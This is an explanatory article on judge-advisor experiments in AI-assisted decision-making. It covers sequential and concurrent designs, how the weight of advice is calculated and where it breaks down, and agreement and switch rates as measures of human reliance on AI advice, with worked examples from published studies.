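# The judge-advisor paradigm in AI-assisted decisions, and agreement with AI answers as a measure of reliance

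## How does a judge-advisor experiment work?

A judge-advisor experiment studies how people use advice, either in a laboratory or online. An advisor recommends an answer to a question, and a judge makes the final decision. Psychologists devised the set-up in the 1990s to study advice between people, and since about 2020 many researchers have used it with an AI system as the advisor. This resembles the use of AI in medicine, law or education, where a system makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers often score these experiments by counting how often the person's answer matches the AI's and treat the count as a sign of reliance or trust, though what it can show depends on how the experiment is run.

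### One trial from start to finish

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 workers on the Japanese crowdsourcing platform Lancers who received advice from one, three or five AIs. Some participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, others whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again, and others a stranger's income. Their trials include every step of the standard procedure, which is easiest to follow in the income task.

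The participant, who is the judge, first reads a short profile of a person, listing gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly working hours. The participant has to decide whether the person earned more or less than 50,000 dollars a year. The profiles come from US census data, and participants know they reflect American conditions around 1994.

The participant picks one of the two options and rates their confidence in it on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6. They give this initial answer before any recommendation appears, so the researchers can treat it as the participant's own.

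The participant then sees the AI's advice, which is a prediction with a brief explanation in ordinary language. To check whether they have read the explanation, the experiment has them pick out the features it highlighted. With three or five AIs, the recommendations appear one after another, each with its own check.

Last, the participant answers the same question and rates their confidence again. They may keep or change their first answer, and this second response is the final answer. To make sure people understood this, Tsuchiya and Baba gave them a quiz before the experiment that asked, among other things, whether they could change a prediction after receiving the advice. Only those with full marks continued. Each participant then completed three practice cases, with the correct answers shown afterwards, and fifty real ones.

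For each case, the researchers have the judge's two answers and two confidence ratings, along with the AI's recommendation. They also know the correct answer, because the census data include the person's income. They can then tell whether the judge initially disagreed with the AI, whether the judge changed answers, and whether the change was for the better. A judge may also keep an answer but feel more or less sure of it after reading the advice, which only the confidence ratings show. When the AIs on a panel disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba counted a judge as relying on them if the final answer matched the majority's.

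The advisors in this experiment were decision trees, small models that sort a case by a series of branching tests and are much simpler than a chatbot. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many of them and kept those that classified exactly 35 of the 50 cases correctly. The language model GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. An advisor that is right 70 per cent of the time suits the experiment because a judge who could safely copy every recommendation would have nothing to weigh. For a similar reason, the researchers chose tasks with an unaided accuracy (how often people answer correctly without the AI) of 60 to 70 per cent, so the judges usually had an opinion of their own to compare with the advice.

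After the fifty cases, the participants filled in a questionnaire with questions such as whether the AI had guided their opinion and whether it seemed more intelligent than they were. Their responses are a different kind of evidence from their answers in the trials. Reliance is letting the AI's answer determine one's own, whereas trust is the attitude that the AI will help when the outcome is uncertain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between a behaviour and a psychological state in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and add that people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

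### Why only the judge decides

The division of roles comes from the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, recounts their reasons. Most research on group decisions dealt with equals who reach a joint verdict, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither dealt much with cases like a patient who hears a doctor's recommendation, or a manager who consults the staff and then decides alone. Sniezek and Buckley wanted an experiment that reproduced the imbalance in such cases, where several people contribute but one stays in control and bears the responsibility.

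The unequal roles also make the results easier to interpret. When equals decide by discussion, status or the wish to compromise may affect the outcome as much as anyone's opinion on the question. In Sniezek and Buckley's set-up, one person decides and the other only passes on a recommendation, which separates the advice from most of these social influences. Researchers therefore have better grounds for attributing a change between the first and second answers to the recommendation.

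In many studies, as Treffenstädt points out, the advisor was a series of computer-generated numbers or a set of answers that people had given in an earlier experiment. Even when real people served as advisors, they typically gave written advice and could not react to what the judge did with it. Sniezek and two colleagues objected in 2004 that this kind of research could not fully explain how judges and advisors interact. Their objection is fair if the subject is human relationships, but it matters less for studying what a person does with a recommendation on a screen.

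*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early literature and became the usual reference. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 later articles, published between 2006 and 2020. About four-fifths of them reported laboratory experiments, typically using a simpler version of the income trial. Participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then give a revised estimate. They cannot choose whether to receive advice, have no relationship with the advisor before or after the experiment, and decide within minutes. Often the only thing at stake is a payment that depends on their performance.

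When the question has a numerical answer, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between the judge's first estimate and the advice. When the judge chooses between options, researchers usually count how many final answers match the advice, or how many judges switched to it.

### How AI took the advisor's place

An anonymous advisor who supplies only an answer is easy to replace with a machine. Treffenstädt cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor that used statistical forecasts as advice in 1995, the same year as Sniezek and Buckley's paper. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge in studies with an AI advisor to only around 2020, and note that most of these studies used models that sort a case into one of a few categories, as the income model does. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021)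 took the paradigm directly from psychology to compare how people use advice from a human and from an AI.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines AI-assisted decision-making as an arrangement in which an AI-based aid provides recommendations and humans make the final decisions. This matches the judge-advisor roles, and Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explicitly cast the human as the judge and the AI as the advisor. They also argue that leaving the decision with the human keeps a person accountable for the outcome while the AI makes recommendations. This reason did not arise in the same form with human advisors.

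Using an AI advisor instead of a live human gives experimenters somewhat more control. They can set the AI's accuracy in advance, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, and they can give every participant the same advice while varying how they describe its origin. Both are harder with a live human advisor, whose performance may vary.

### Advice after the initial answer, or together with the question

The income trial uses a sequential design, in which the researchers record an initial answer, show the advice and then record a final answer. Many experiments on AI assistance use a concurrent design instead. The judge sees the question and the advice together and gives one answer. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) used both designs. Participants tried to detect deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and received the AI's advice either as they made their decision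 or after a first evaluation of their own.

The concurrent design is realistic. Working software often displays its recommendation at once to save time, and few people write down their own verdict before they look. But with only one answer per question, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed it. If the AI labels a clip as fake and the participant answers "fake", the participant may have spotted the forgery without help, or may have been about to answer "genuine" and deferred to the AI. This is Casolin and colleagues' main objection to older measures of reliance. They argue that without the judge's performance before the advice, nobody can separate reliance on the AI from an outcome that would have occurred anyway.

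Researchers who use a concurrent design don't observe how each participant would have answered without the AI, but they can recover some of this information. They can measure unaided accuracy by having a second group answer the same questions without the AI, or by switching the advice off for some of each participant's questions. With enough data, they can also fit a statistical model that uses a person's general ability and a question's difficulty to estimate how likely that person was to answer correctly alone. They can then estimate how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's.

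A sequential design records the judge's answer before they see the advice, but it can't always show whether the advice had an effect. If the initial answer already matches the advice, only a change in confidence can reveal an effect. When a question has just two possible answers, a judge who first disagrees with the AI and then changes their mind for independent reasons will give the AI's answer, just as a judge who defers to it would. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a comparison group that answers twice with no advice in between. Committing to an initial answer may also change how people treat the advice that follows.

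Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, shortened the sequential design by leaving out advice that would only have confirmed the judge's view. Their 216 participants in the United Kingdom judged twenty cases in each of two tasks. They used patient data to decide whether someone had cardiovascular disease, and match statistics to decide whether the home side had won a football match. Depending on the participant, the model's input variables had supposedly been selected by an algorithm, by experts, or by both, but the advice itself was the same for everyone. Participants gave an initial answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They saw the model's recommendation and answered again only if it differed from their answer.

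Kornowicz and Thommes left out advice that matched the judge's own answer. They argue that such advice is redundant in a yes-or-no question, and in a pre-study with ten students, nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed. Leaving it out also made the experiment more efficient, though it would save little with numerical estimates, where the judge's and advisor's figures seldom match.

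Ten students are a small sample, but the argument is plausible for answers. It is weaker for confidence. Kornowicz and Thommes had explained the rule in the instructions, so participants who saw no advice could conclude that the model agreed with them. This may have made them more confident, but the researchers could not tell because they did not collect a second confidence rating in those cases. Tsuchiya and Baba could measure this effect because they showed the advice every time and asked for confidence twice.

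In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, a screen without advice meant that the model agreed, but missing advice can also mean that the AI recommended nothing. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with one of two AIs. One gave advice on every decision. The other abstained on some of them, and its users knew that it advised selectively. The researchers picked the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice equal in both groups, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the experience of a selective advisor rather than from better advice. They observe that earlier theories of advice-taking assume there is always a recommendation to weigh. When the AI abstains, the decision drops out of any count of how often people followed its advice.

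## How is the influence of numerical advice calculated?

When the judge and the advisor both answer with a number, researchers usually measure the influence of the advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, work through the formula for a judge who starts at 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 pounds out of a possible 13, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. Rearranging the formula shows where the name comes from:

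final estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial estimate

The final estimate is a weighted average of the advice (38 per cent) and the judge's first guess (62 per cent). The advice has a weight of 0 if the judge stays at 150, 1 if the judge changes to 163, and 0.5 if the final estimate is 156.5, halfway between the two.

The judge's final estimate can fall outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice. A judge who moves away from the advice to 147 has a weight of −0.23, and one who moves past it to 170 has a weight of 1.54. Logg and her co-authors truncated such values, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses a version of the formula with absolute distances, which ignores the direction of the move, and excludes the 3 per cent of cases in which the final estimate fell outside the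 range. Without that exclusion, the judge who moved to 147 would appear to have moved towards the advice.

### Advice from other people

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the measure to experiments that Harvey and Fischer published in 1997. Participants estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map, then saw advice that supposedly came from other people who had done the same task. The average weight given to the advice was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Later experiments with general-knowledge questions, forecasts and visual estimates gave similar results. Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting, because people give their own estimate more weight than someone else's.

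Whether discounting advice is a mistake depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, with variance σ². If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is ((1 − w)² + w²)σ². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half the variance of either estimate alone, because the errors partly cancel out. At a weight of 0.3 it is 0.58σ², so a judge who discounts to the usual degree still gets most of the benefit. The best weight rises with the advisor's accuracy, and is 0.8 if the advisor's error variance is a quarter of the judge's. A weight of 0.5, which researchers often treat as the rational standard, is therefore best only when the two are about equally accurate.

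Judges give more weight to good advisors than to poor ones. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) randomly paired participants with a poor or a good advisor for a series of general-knowledge questions. Pálfi and her co-authors report that the average weight was 0.26 for the poor advisor and 0.52 for the good one. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. They argue that judges discount advice because they have access to the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. Other psychologists attribute discounting to overconfidence, or to a tendency to stay close to the first number one thought of.

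*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. The description was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference. Bailey and colleagues warn that when a description is wrong, people may neglect accurate advice or put too much weight on bad advice.

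Discounting is common, but in some tasks people give advice more weight than their own estimates. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024) showed 156 Australian adults twelve pictures of jars and asked how many coins each contained. The advice was always within 5 per cent of the truth, though the participants did not know this and learned nothing about its source. The average weight given to advice was between 0.62 and 0.67 in all three age groups. Participants had little confidence in their own counting before they saw the advice, with each group averaging below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

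### Advice from algorithms

Logg and her co-authors used the weight of advice to test whether people treat an algorithm differently from a human advisor. In their main experiments, every participant saw the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, so any difference in weight came from the label. The advice was usually an average of earlier participants' estimates, which made either label truthful. Participants estimated a person's weight, forecast the chart position of songs, and predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date.

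| Task | Average weight, advice labelled as an algorithm's | Average weight, advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight, human advice from a group | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Body weight, human advice from one person | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and her co-authors called this preference algorithm appreciation. They described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

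That expectation came in large part from work on algorithm aversion, especially a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They had found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. But many of those participants were choosing between the algorithm and their own judgment, so overconfidence could be mistaken for a dislike of algorithms. When Logg and her co-authors tested this with a similar choice, 88 per cent of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own.

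People preferred the algorithm's advice but still gave it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. An average of 314 estimates should get a weight close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave the single person 0.24, much nearer the 0.5 that is right for one equally accurate person. In a comparison of 70 national security professionals with 301 online participants, the professionals heavily discounted all advice, whichever label it had. With advice from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

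Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, repeated the comparison in three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated the size of crowds in photographs. They were told that the advice came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the advice was always correct, and the algorithm label raised its weight by about 0.11. The gap widened by 0.04 on harder photographs. In the second experiment, each participant received both kinds of advice, and the algorithm's advice got more weight only on the hard photographs. In the third, half of the advice was twice the true number. Bad advice lowered the weight by 0.11 if it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 if it came from the algorithm. People preferred the algorithm but were less tolerant of its errors, which is consistent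 with both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion.

Pálfi and her co-authors tested doctors with a cancer risk calculator that was already part of the software used in British general practice. The 157 general practitioners read descriptions of about twenty invented patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer. For each one, they estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease, saw the calculator's figure and estimated again. They had to type their answer a second time even if it had not changed, so that nobody would keep it out of laziness. The average weight was 0.54, far above that of the national security professionals, so experts do not always resist algorithms. However, the study had no human advisor for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the doctors preferred advice from a machine to advice from a person.

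The study also found that doctors did not dismiss advice that was far from their own view, although experienced practitioners had claimed in earlier interviews to ignore an algorithm when it contradicted them. The doctors' first estimates were on average 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's, and they moved about 10 points towards it. They moved further when the gap was larger. At small gaps, each extra point of disagreement added about 0.78 points of movement, and this declined only slightly as the gap grew. Half of the doctors had read how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no significant difference to how far they moved.

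Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) collected enough answers from each of 89 people to study distance person by person. Participants judged the proportion of blue and orange in a moving display, received a computerised recommendation on most of about a hundred trials, answered again and then saw the true proportion. The recommendations were accurate at first, then much worse, then accurate again. The average weight participants gave them fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and recovered only to 0.46. In the last phase, participants' first estimates were better than at the start, but their final estimates were worse because the weight had not fully recovered.

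Love and colleagues then compared three explanations of each person's behaviour. The person might always move the same share of the distance to the recommendation, move a larger share when the recommendation was far away because they doubted themselves, or move a smaller share when it was far away because they doubted the machine. Moving a constant share was the most common strategy. It fitted best for 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases, but for only 36 in both. "Averaging" in the paper's title refers to this strategy, and the share need not be half.

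A constant share has a drawback, since the algorithm is more useful in some cases than in others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people who blend their judgment with an algorithm's rely on the algorithm too much when they have valuable knowledge of their own, and too little when they do not.

More recent results suggest that how AI advice compares with human advice depends on who the human is. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. Logg's human advisors were ordinary participants, who are easier to outdo than experts. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tried to produce aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect. In their two preregistered studies, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation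 Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, people still discounted the same advice less if they believed it came from an algorithm.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two bodies of work. According to its abstract on IFP, a research digest edited at New York University, people are averse to AI unless they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. When either condition fails, they prefer humans by half a standard deviation. This fits the experiments with crowds and body weights, where the tasks don't call for personal treatment. But the meta-analysis pools attitudes with behaviour and found more appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour, so it does not show how far people would move an estimate.

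### Where the ratio breaks down

The formula divides by the distance between the advice and the initial estimate, so the weight is undefined when the two are the same. In that case, as *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains, a judge who keeps the first answer and one who adopts the advice end up with the same number. That study, which compares patients with schizophrenia and a control group, excluded 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason, and Pálfi and her co-authors excluded 7 per cent.

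These exclusions can distort the sample, because they remove the judges who already agreed with the advisor. They also remove every case in which advice might have reassured a judge without changing the answer. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice on ordinary questions was the correct answer, so the excluded cases were the ones participants had got right on their own. Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, treats the weight cautiously because it can be calculated only when the judge's first estimate differs from the advice, and adds that it does not measure the quality of the decision.

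Problems also arise when the judge's first estimate is close to the advice but not equal to it. A judge who starts at 162 pounds, sees advice of 163 and ends at 165 has a weight of 3. Ending at 160 would give −2. If the judge had started at 133, moving two pounds away from the advice would have given only −0.07. When the advice is close, an entry error or a preference for round numbers can therefore produce an extreme weight and distort the average.

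One remedy is to leave out advice close to the judge's first answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* drops cases where the gap is less than five units, which makes the ratio more stable but discards more of the judges who nearly agreed with the advice. Truncation keeps these cases but introduces its own bias. A judge who means to ignore the advice may, when using a slider, land slightly to either side of the first answer. Truncation changes slips away from the advice to 0 but keeps slips towards it, so the average is above 0. For the same reason, a judge who means to adopt the advice in full will average less than 1.

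Love and colleagues found that truncating weights to the range from 0 to 1 can change their distribution considerably. Their participants answered on a slider, and 26 per cent of the weights fell outside that range. After truncation, a chart of the weights had tall peaks at 0 and 1, as if many people had either ignored the recommendation or copied it exactly. The peaks nearly disappeared in a chart of the original values. Truncation distorts the results less in experiments where people type their answers. In an influential 2009 study by Soll and Larrick, only 4.6 per cent of weights fell outside the range, so truncation did not produce most of the weights at its peaks.

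Even if every weight is exact, the average can hide how individual judges used the advice. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the judges ignored it and the other half adopted it. The doctors' average was 0.54, but only 12 per cent of their weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. They kept their own estimate in 29.0 per cent of cases and adopted the calculator's in 27.2 per cent. A patient whose doctor disregards the calculator is little affected by another doctor copying it.

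### Separating the decision to use advice from the amount used

Himmelstein and Budescu propose a model with two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to the second stage and settles how far to move. The average weight then has two sources:

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average weight

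If half the judges decline the advice, 30 per cent adopt it and 20 per cent compromise with a weight of 0.5, the average weight is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average would also be 0.4 if every judge compromised with a weight of 0.4. The model estimates the stages separately, so researchers can test whether a label, or the distance of the advice from the judge's initial estimate, affects the decision to use the advice or the amount used.

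Applying the model to the data of Logg and her co-authors changes the interpretation of algorithm appreciation. The label affected the first stage, where both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt a number outright if they thought an algorithm had produced it. It did not drive how far people moved when they compromised. The difference between 0.45 and 0.30 therefore reflects more people adopting the algorithm's number outright, rather than a typical participant moving somewhat further towards it.

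In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the experiments differed widely, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. A low average weight may therefore have different causes in different experiments, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution of weights before explaining the average.

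Love and colleagues suggest another fix, which is to plot how far a person moves on each trial against how far the advice was from their initial estimate, and use the slope of the best-fitting line as the measure. Someone who always moves halfway to the advice has a slope of 0.5. In the simplest version, where the line passes through zero, the slope equals an average of the person's weights on individual trials, with each trial counted in proportion to the square of the advice's distance. A trial with a distance of 1 counts a hundredth as much as one with a distance of 10, and a trial where the advice matches the initial estimate adds nothing. Advice close to the initial estimate therefore can't dominate the result, and researchers don't need to truncate any values.

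The calculation method can affect the measured weight of advice as much as the choice of advisor does. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the human expert's average weight was 0.44 after truncation and the removal of close advice, but 0.55 in a regression that pooled the answers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). That difference is larger than the one between the expert and the personal AI. Weights are therefore hard to compare between experiments that used different methods.

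The two fixes address different problems. A slope of 0.5 can still come from a person who ignores half of the advice and copies the rest, although the plot would show two separate lines. The two-stage model detects such a person easily, but it relies on values of exactly 0 and 1, which are rare when people answer on a slider, so it is better suited to typed answers.

Both methods need an initial estimate, which a concurrent design does not record. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated the weight without one. In an eight-month forecasting tournament, they showed a statistical model's predictions to some participants and withheld them from others. They used the second group's forecasts to approximate what the first group would have believed without the model. If people mix their own belief with the model's forecast, seeing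 it should move their average forecast towards the model's and bring their forecasts closer together. From these two changes, Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that participants gave a weight of 0.86 to their own beliefs and 0.14 to the model's forecast, on average. The method depends on the two groups being alike, and it does not give a weight for any individual answer.

### Why the formula fails for yes-or-no answers

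On a yes-or-no question, the judge cannot move partway toward the advice. Suppose a judge must decide whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, with "no" counting as 0 and "yes" as 1. If the judge begins with "no" and the AI recommends "yes", the weight is 0 if the judge stays with "no" and 1 if the judge switches. A judge who becomes less sure but still answers "no" gets the same 0 as one who ignored the advice.

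The weight is undefined when the judge and the AI agree from the start, which happens often when there are only two options. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the AI was right in 70 per cent of cases. If people alone are right in 65 per cent and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, both are right in 45.5 per cent of cases and both wrong in 10.5 per cent. They therefore agree in 56 per cent of cases, so the weight cannot be calculated for more than half of the trials. With several options, the formula also fails because answer B does not lie halfway between A and C.

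For a yes-or-no question, researchers can restore a numerical scale by asking the judge how probable a "yes" is. The weight of advice then measures the change in the judge's belief, while counting matches or switches measures the decision itself. The two may differ. A judge who goes from 55 to 95 per cent still answers "yes", whereas one who goes only from 45 to 55 per cent changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

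## Why is agreement with the AI used to measure reliance?

When judges choose between options, researchers usually count how often their answers match the AI's or how often they switch to the AI's answer. Both measures spread through research on AI assistance after a few experiments published between 2018 and 2020, in which researchers called the behavior they counted "trust."

### How the agreement rate and the switch rate differ

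Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, defined the two measures in the form that many later studies use:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

switch rate = initial disagreements after which the judge adopts the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

Suppose a judge answers five yes-or-no questions in a sequential design:

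| Trial | Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Final answer matches the AI's? | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed from the start |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Agreed from the start |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switched |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kept own answer |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | Kept own answer |

Three of the five final answers match the AI's, so the agreement rate is 60 per cent. The judge initially disagreed with the AI on three trials and switched on one of them, so the switch rate is 33 per cent. The rates differ because the agreement rate includes trials 1 and 2, where the judge had already given the same answer without the AI, while the switch rate excludes them.

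If judges keep every answer that the AI confirms, a simple equation connects the two rates:

agreement rate = share of initial agreements + share of initial disagreements × switch rate

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.6. The equation also shows why the agreement rate moves only a little when people change how they treat the AI. Suppose a judge and an AI agree from the start on 70 per cent of questions. If the judge's switch rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agreement rate rises only from 0.76 to 0.85.

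The switch rate is more sensitive than the agreement rate, but it uses fewer answers because it counts only trials where the judge initially disagreed with the AI. With twenty questions and 70 per cent initial agreement, that leaves six trials, so a single switch moves the rate by 17 percentage points. If a judge's initial answers all match the AI's, the switch rate is undefined.

Tsuchiya and Baba reported both rates for their panels of AIs. In one task, the agreement rate with the majority was 0.94 when all five AIs agreed, 0.85 when four did and 0.67 when only three did. The switch rate fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.38 to 0.21. With only three AIs in agreement, about four in five people who had initially disagreed with the majority kept their own answer, but someone who saw only the agreement rate might conclude that most people still followed the majority.

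When a question has more than two options, a judge may start with A, see the AI recommend B and settle on C. The advice may have prompted the change, but neither rate counts it, because the final answer doesn't match the AI's.

### Which trials belong in the switch rate

Some papers divide the number of switches by the number of all trials instead of by the number of initial disagreements. In the example above, this would give one in five, or 20 per cent, rather than 33 per cent.

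Dividing the number of times the judge switches to the AI's answer by the total number of trials makes the result depend on how often the two disagree. A judge who switches in every disagreement would score 60 per cent with an AI that contradicts them on 60 per cent of questions, and 20 per cent with an AI that contradicts them on 20 per cent, despite being equally deferential to both. Dividing by the number of disagreements gives 100 per cent in both cases.

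*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. The paper argues that a level of reliance cannot be defined when the two are the same. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also count switches only where the user's first decision differed from the AI's. In the second of these studies, participants switched in 42.9 per cent of such cases. If they had disagreed with the AI on, say, 30 per cent of trials, those switches would have made up about 13 per cent of all trials.

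*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines the switch rate in two ways. The main text describes it as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice, but the formula in the appendix divides by only the decisions where the user initially disagreed with the AI. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before comparing switch rates from different papers.

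### What makes agreement attractive

Agreement with the AI is used because it measures how people act on advice, which their questionnaire answers may not reflect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose behavioural measures for this reason in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They cited earlier findings that self-reported trust may not reliably indicate behaviour, and argued that behaviour is what ultimately matters when people make decisions with an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance correlated only moderately with their agreement with the AI overall (0.425), and negatively within each explanation condition.

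Agreement also yields a data point for every question, while a questionnaire at the end of an experiment typically yields one rating per person. To test whether people follow an AI more when it is more certain, Zhang and her co-authors had to compare the same person's behaviour on questions where the AI's confidence was high and where it was low. They could not have made this comparison with a single overall rating.

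Much AI advice comes in categories, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on whether a review is fake. The weight of advice does not work for such answers, but researchers can check whether the user's answer matches the AI's, however many options there are, as long as the AI gives a definite recommendation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers commonly measure reliance on classifiers as the rate at which users accept the model's suggestions. The paper itself compares a conversational assistant with a graphical interface for industrial tasks. It asks users how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions, rather than measuring whether they accept individual recommendations.

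Researchers can calculate agreement without knowing the correct answer. This helps when the correct answer won't be known for years, as with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, or when there isn't one. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used a decision designed to have no correct answer, about a flood barrier in an invented city called Harborview. The 407 participants read an expert assessment that recommended a budget for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services, and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. With each of the four versions of the assistant, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it the second time.

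A measure based on accuracy could not have captured this. However, every participant talked to some version of the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked twice. The assistant also had instructions not to recommend a course of action, so the participants who rejected the budget followed the direction of its arguments, which is a looser kind of agreement than adopting a stated answer.

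Finally, agreement can be measured in a concurrent design because it needs only one answer from the judge. The switch rate needs two, but researchers can approximate it if another group has answered the same questions without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for datasets that lack initial answers. Suppose 40 per cent of the unaided group disagree with the AI, but only 25 per cent of the group with advice do. The advice has then reduced disagreement by 15 of the 40 percentage points, which suggests that people accepted it in 37.5 per cent of the cases where they would have disagreed. If everyone in the unaided group agrees with the AI, the rate is undefined because there is no disagreement to reduce. The paper enters a zero for such questions, so its averages may understate how readily people accept advice.

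### The experiments that set the pattern

Yin and her co-authors tested whether people trust a model more after reading that it is accurate. In their first experiment, 1,994 American workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk read about forty real speed dates. For each date, they saw information about the two people, including how one had rated the other's attractiveness, sincerity and sense of fun, and predicted whether the rater wanted to meet the other person again. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their own.

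Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases. These statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four made the same predictions about the forty dates, so every participant saw identical advice. Participants received either a flat 1.50 dollars or 1.50 dollars plus 10 cents for each correct final prediction.

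After twenty dates, participants saw how accurate they and the model had been so far. The figure shown for the model was always 80 per cent. Participants then worked through the other twenty dates and rated how much they had trusted the model in each half, from 1 to 10.

A model that tends to predict what people already think will have a high agreement rate, whatever they believe about its quality. Yin and her co-authors used the same dates and predictions in every group, so they could attribute differences in agreement to the stated accuracy.

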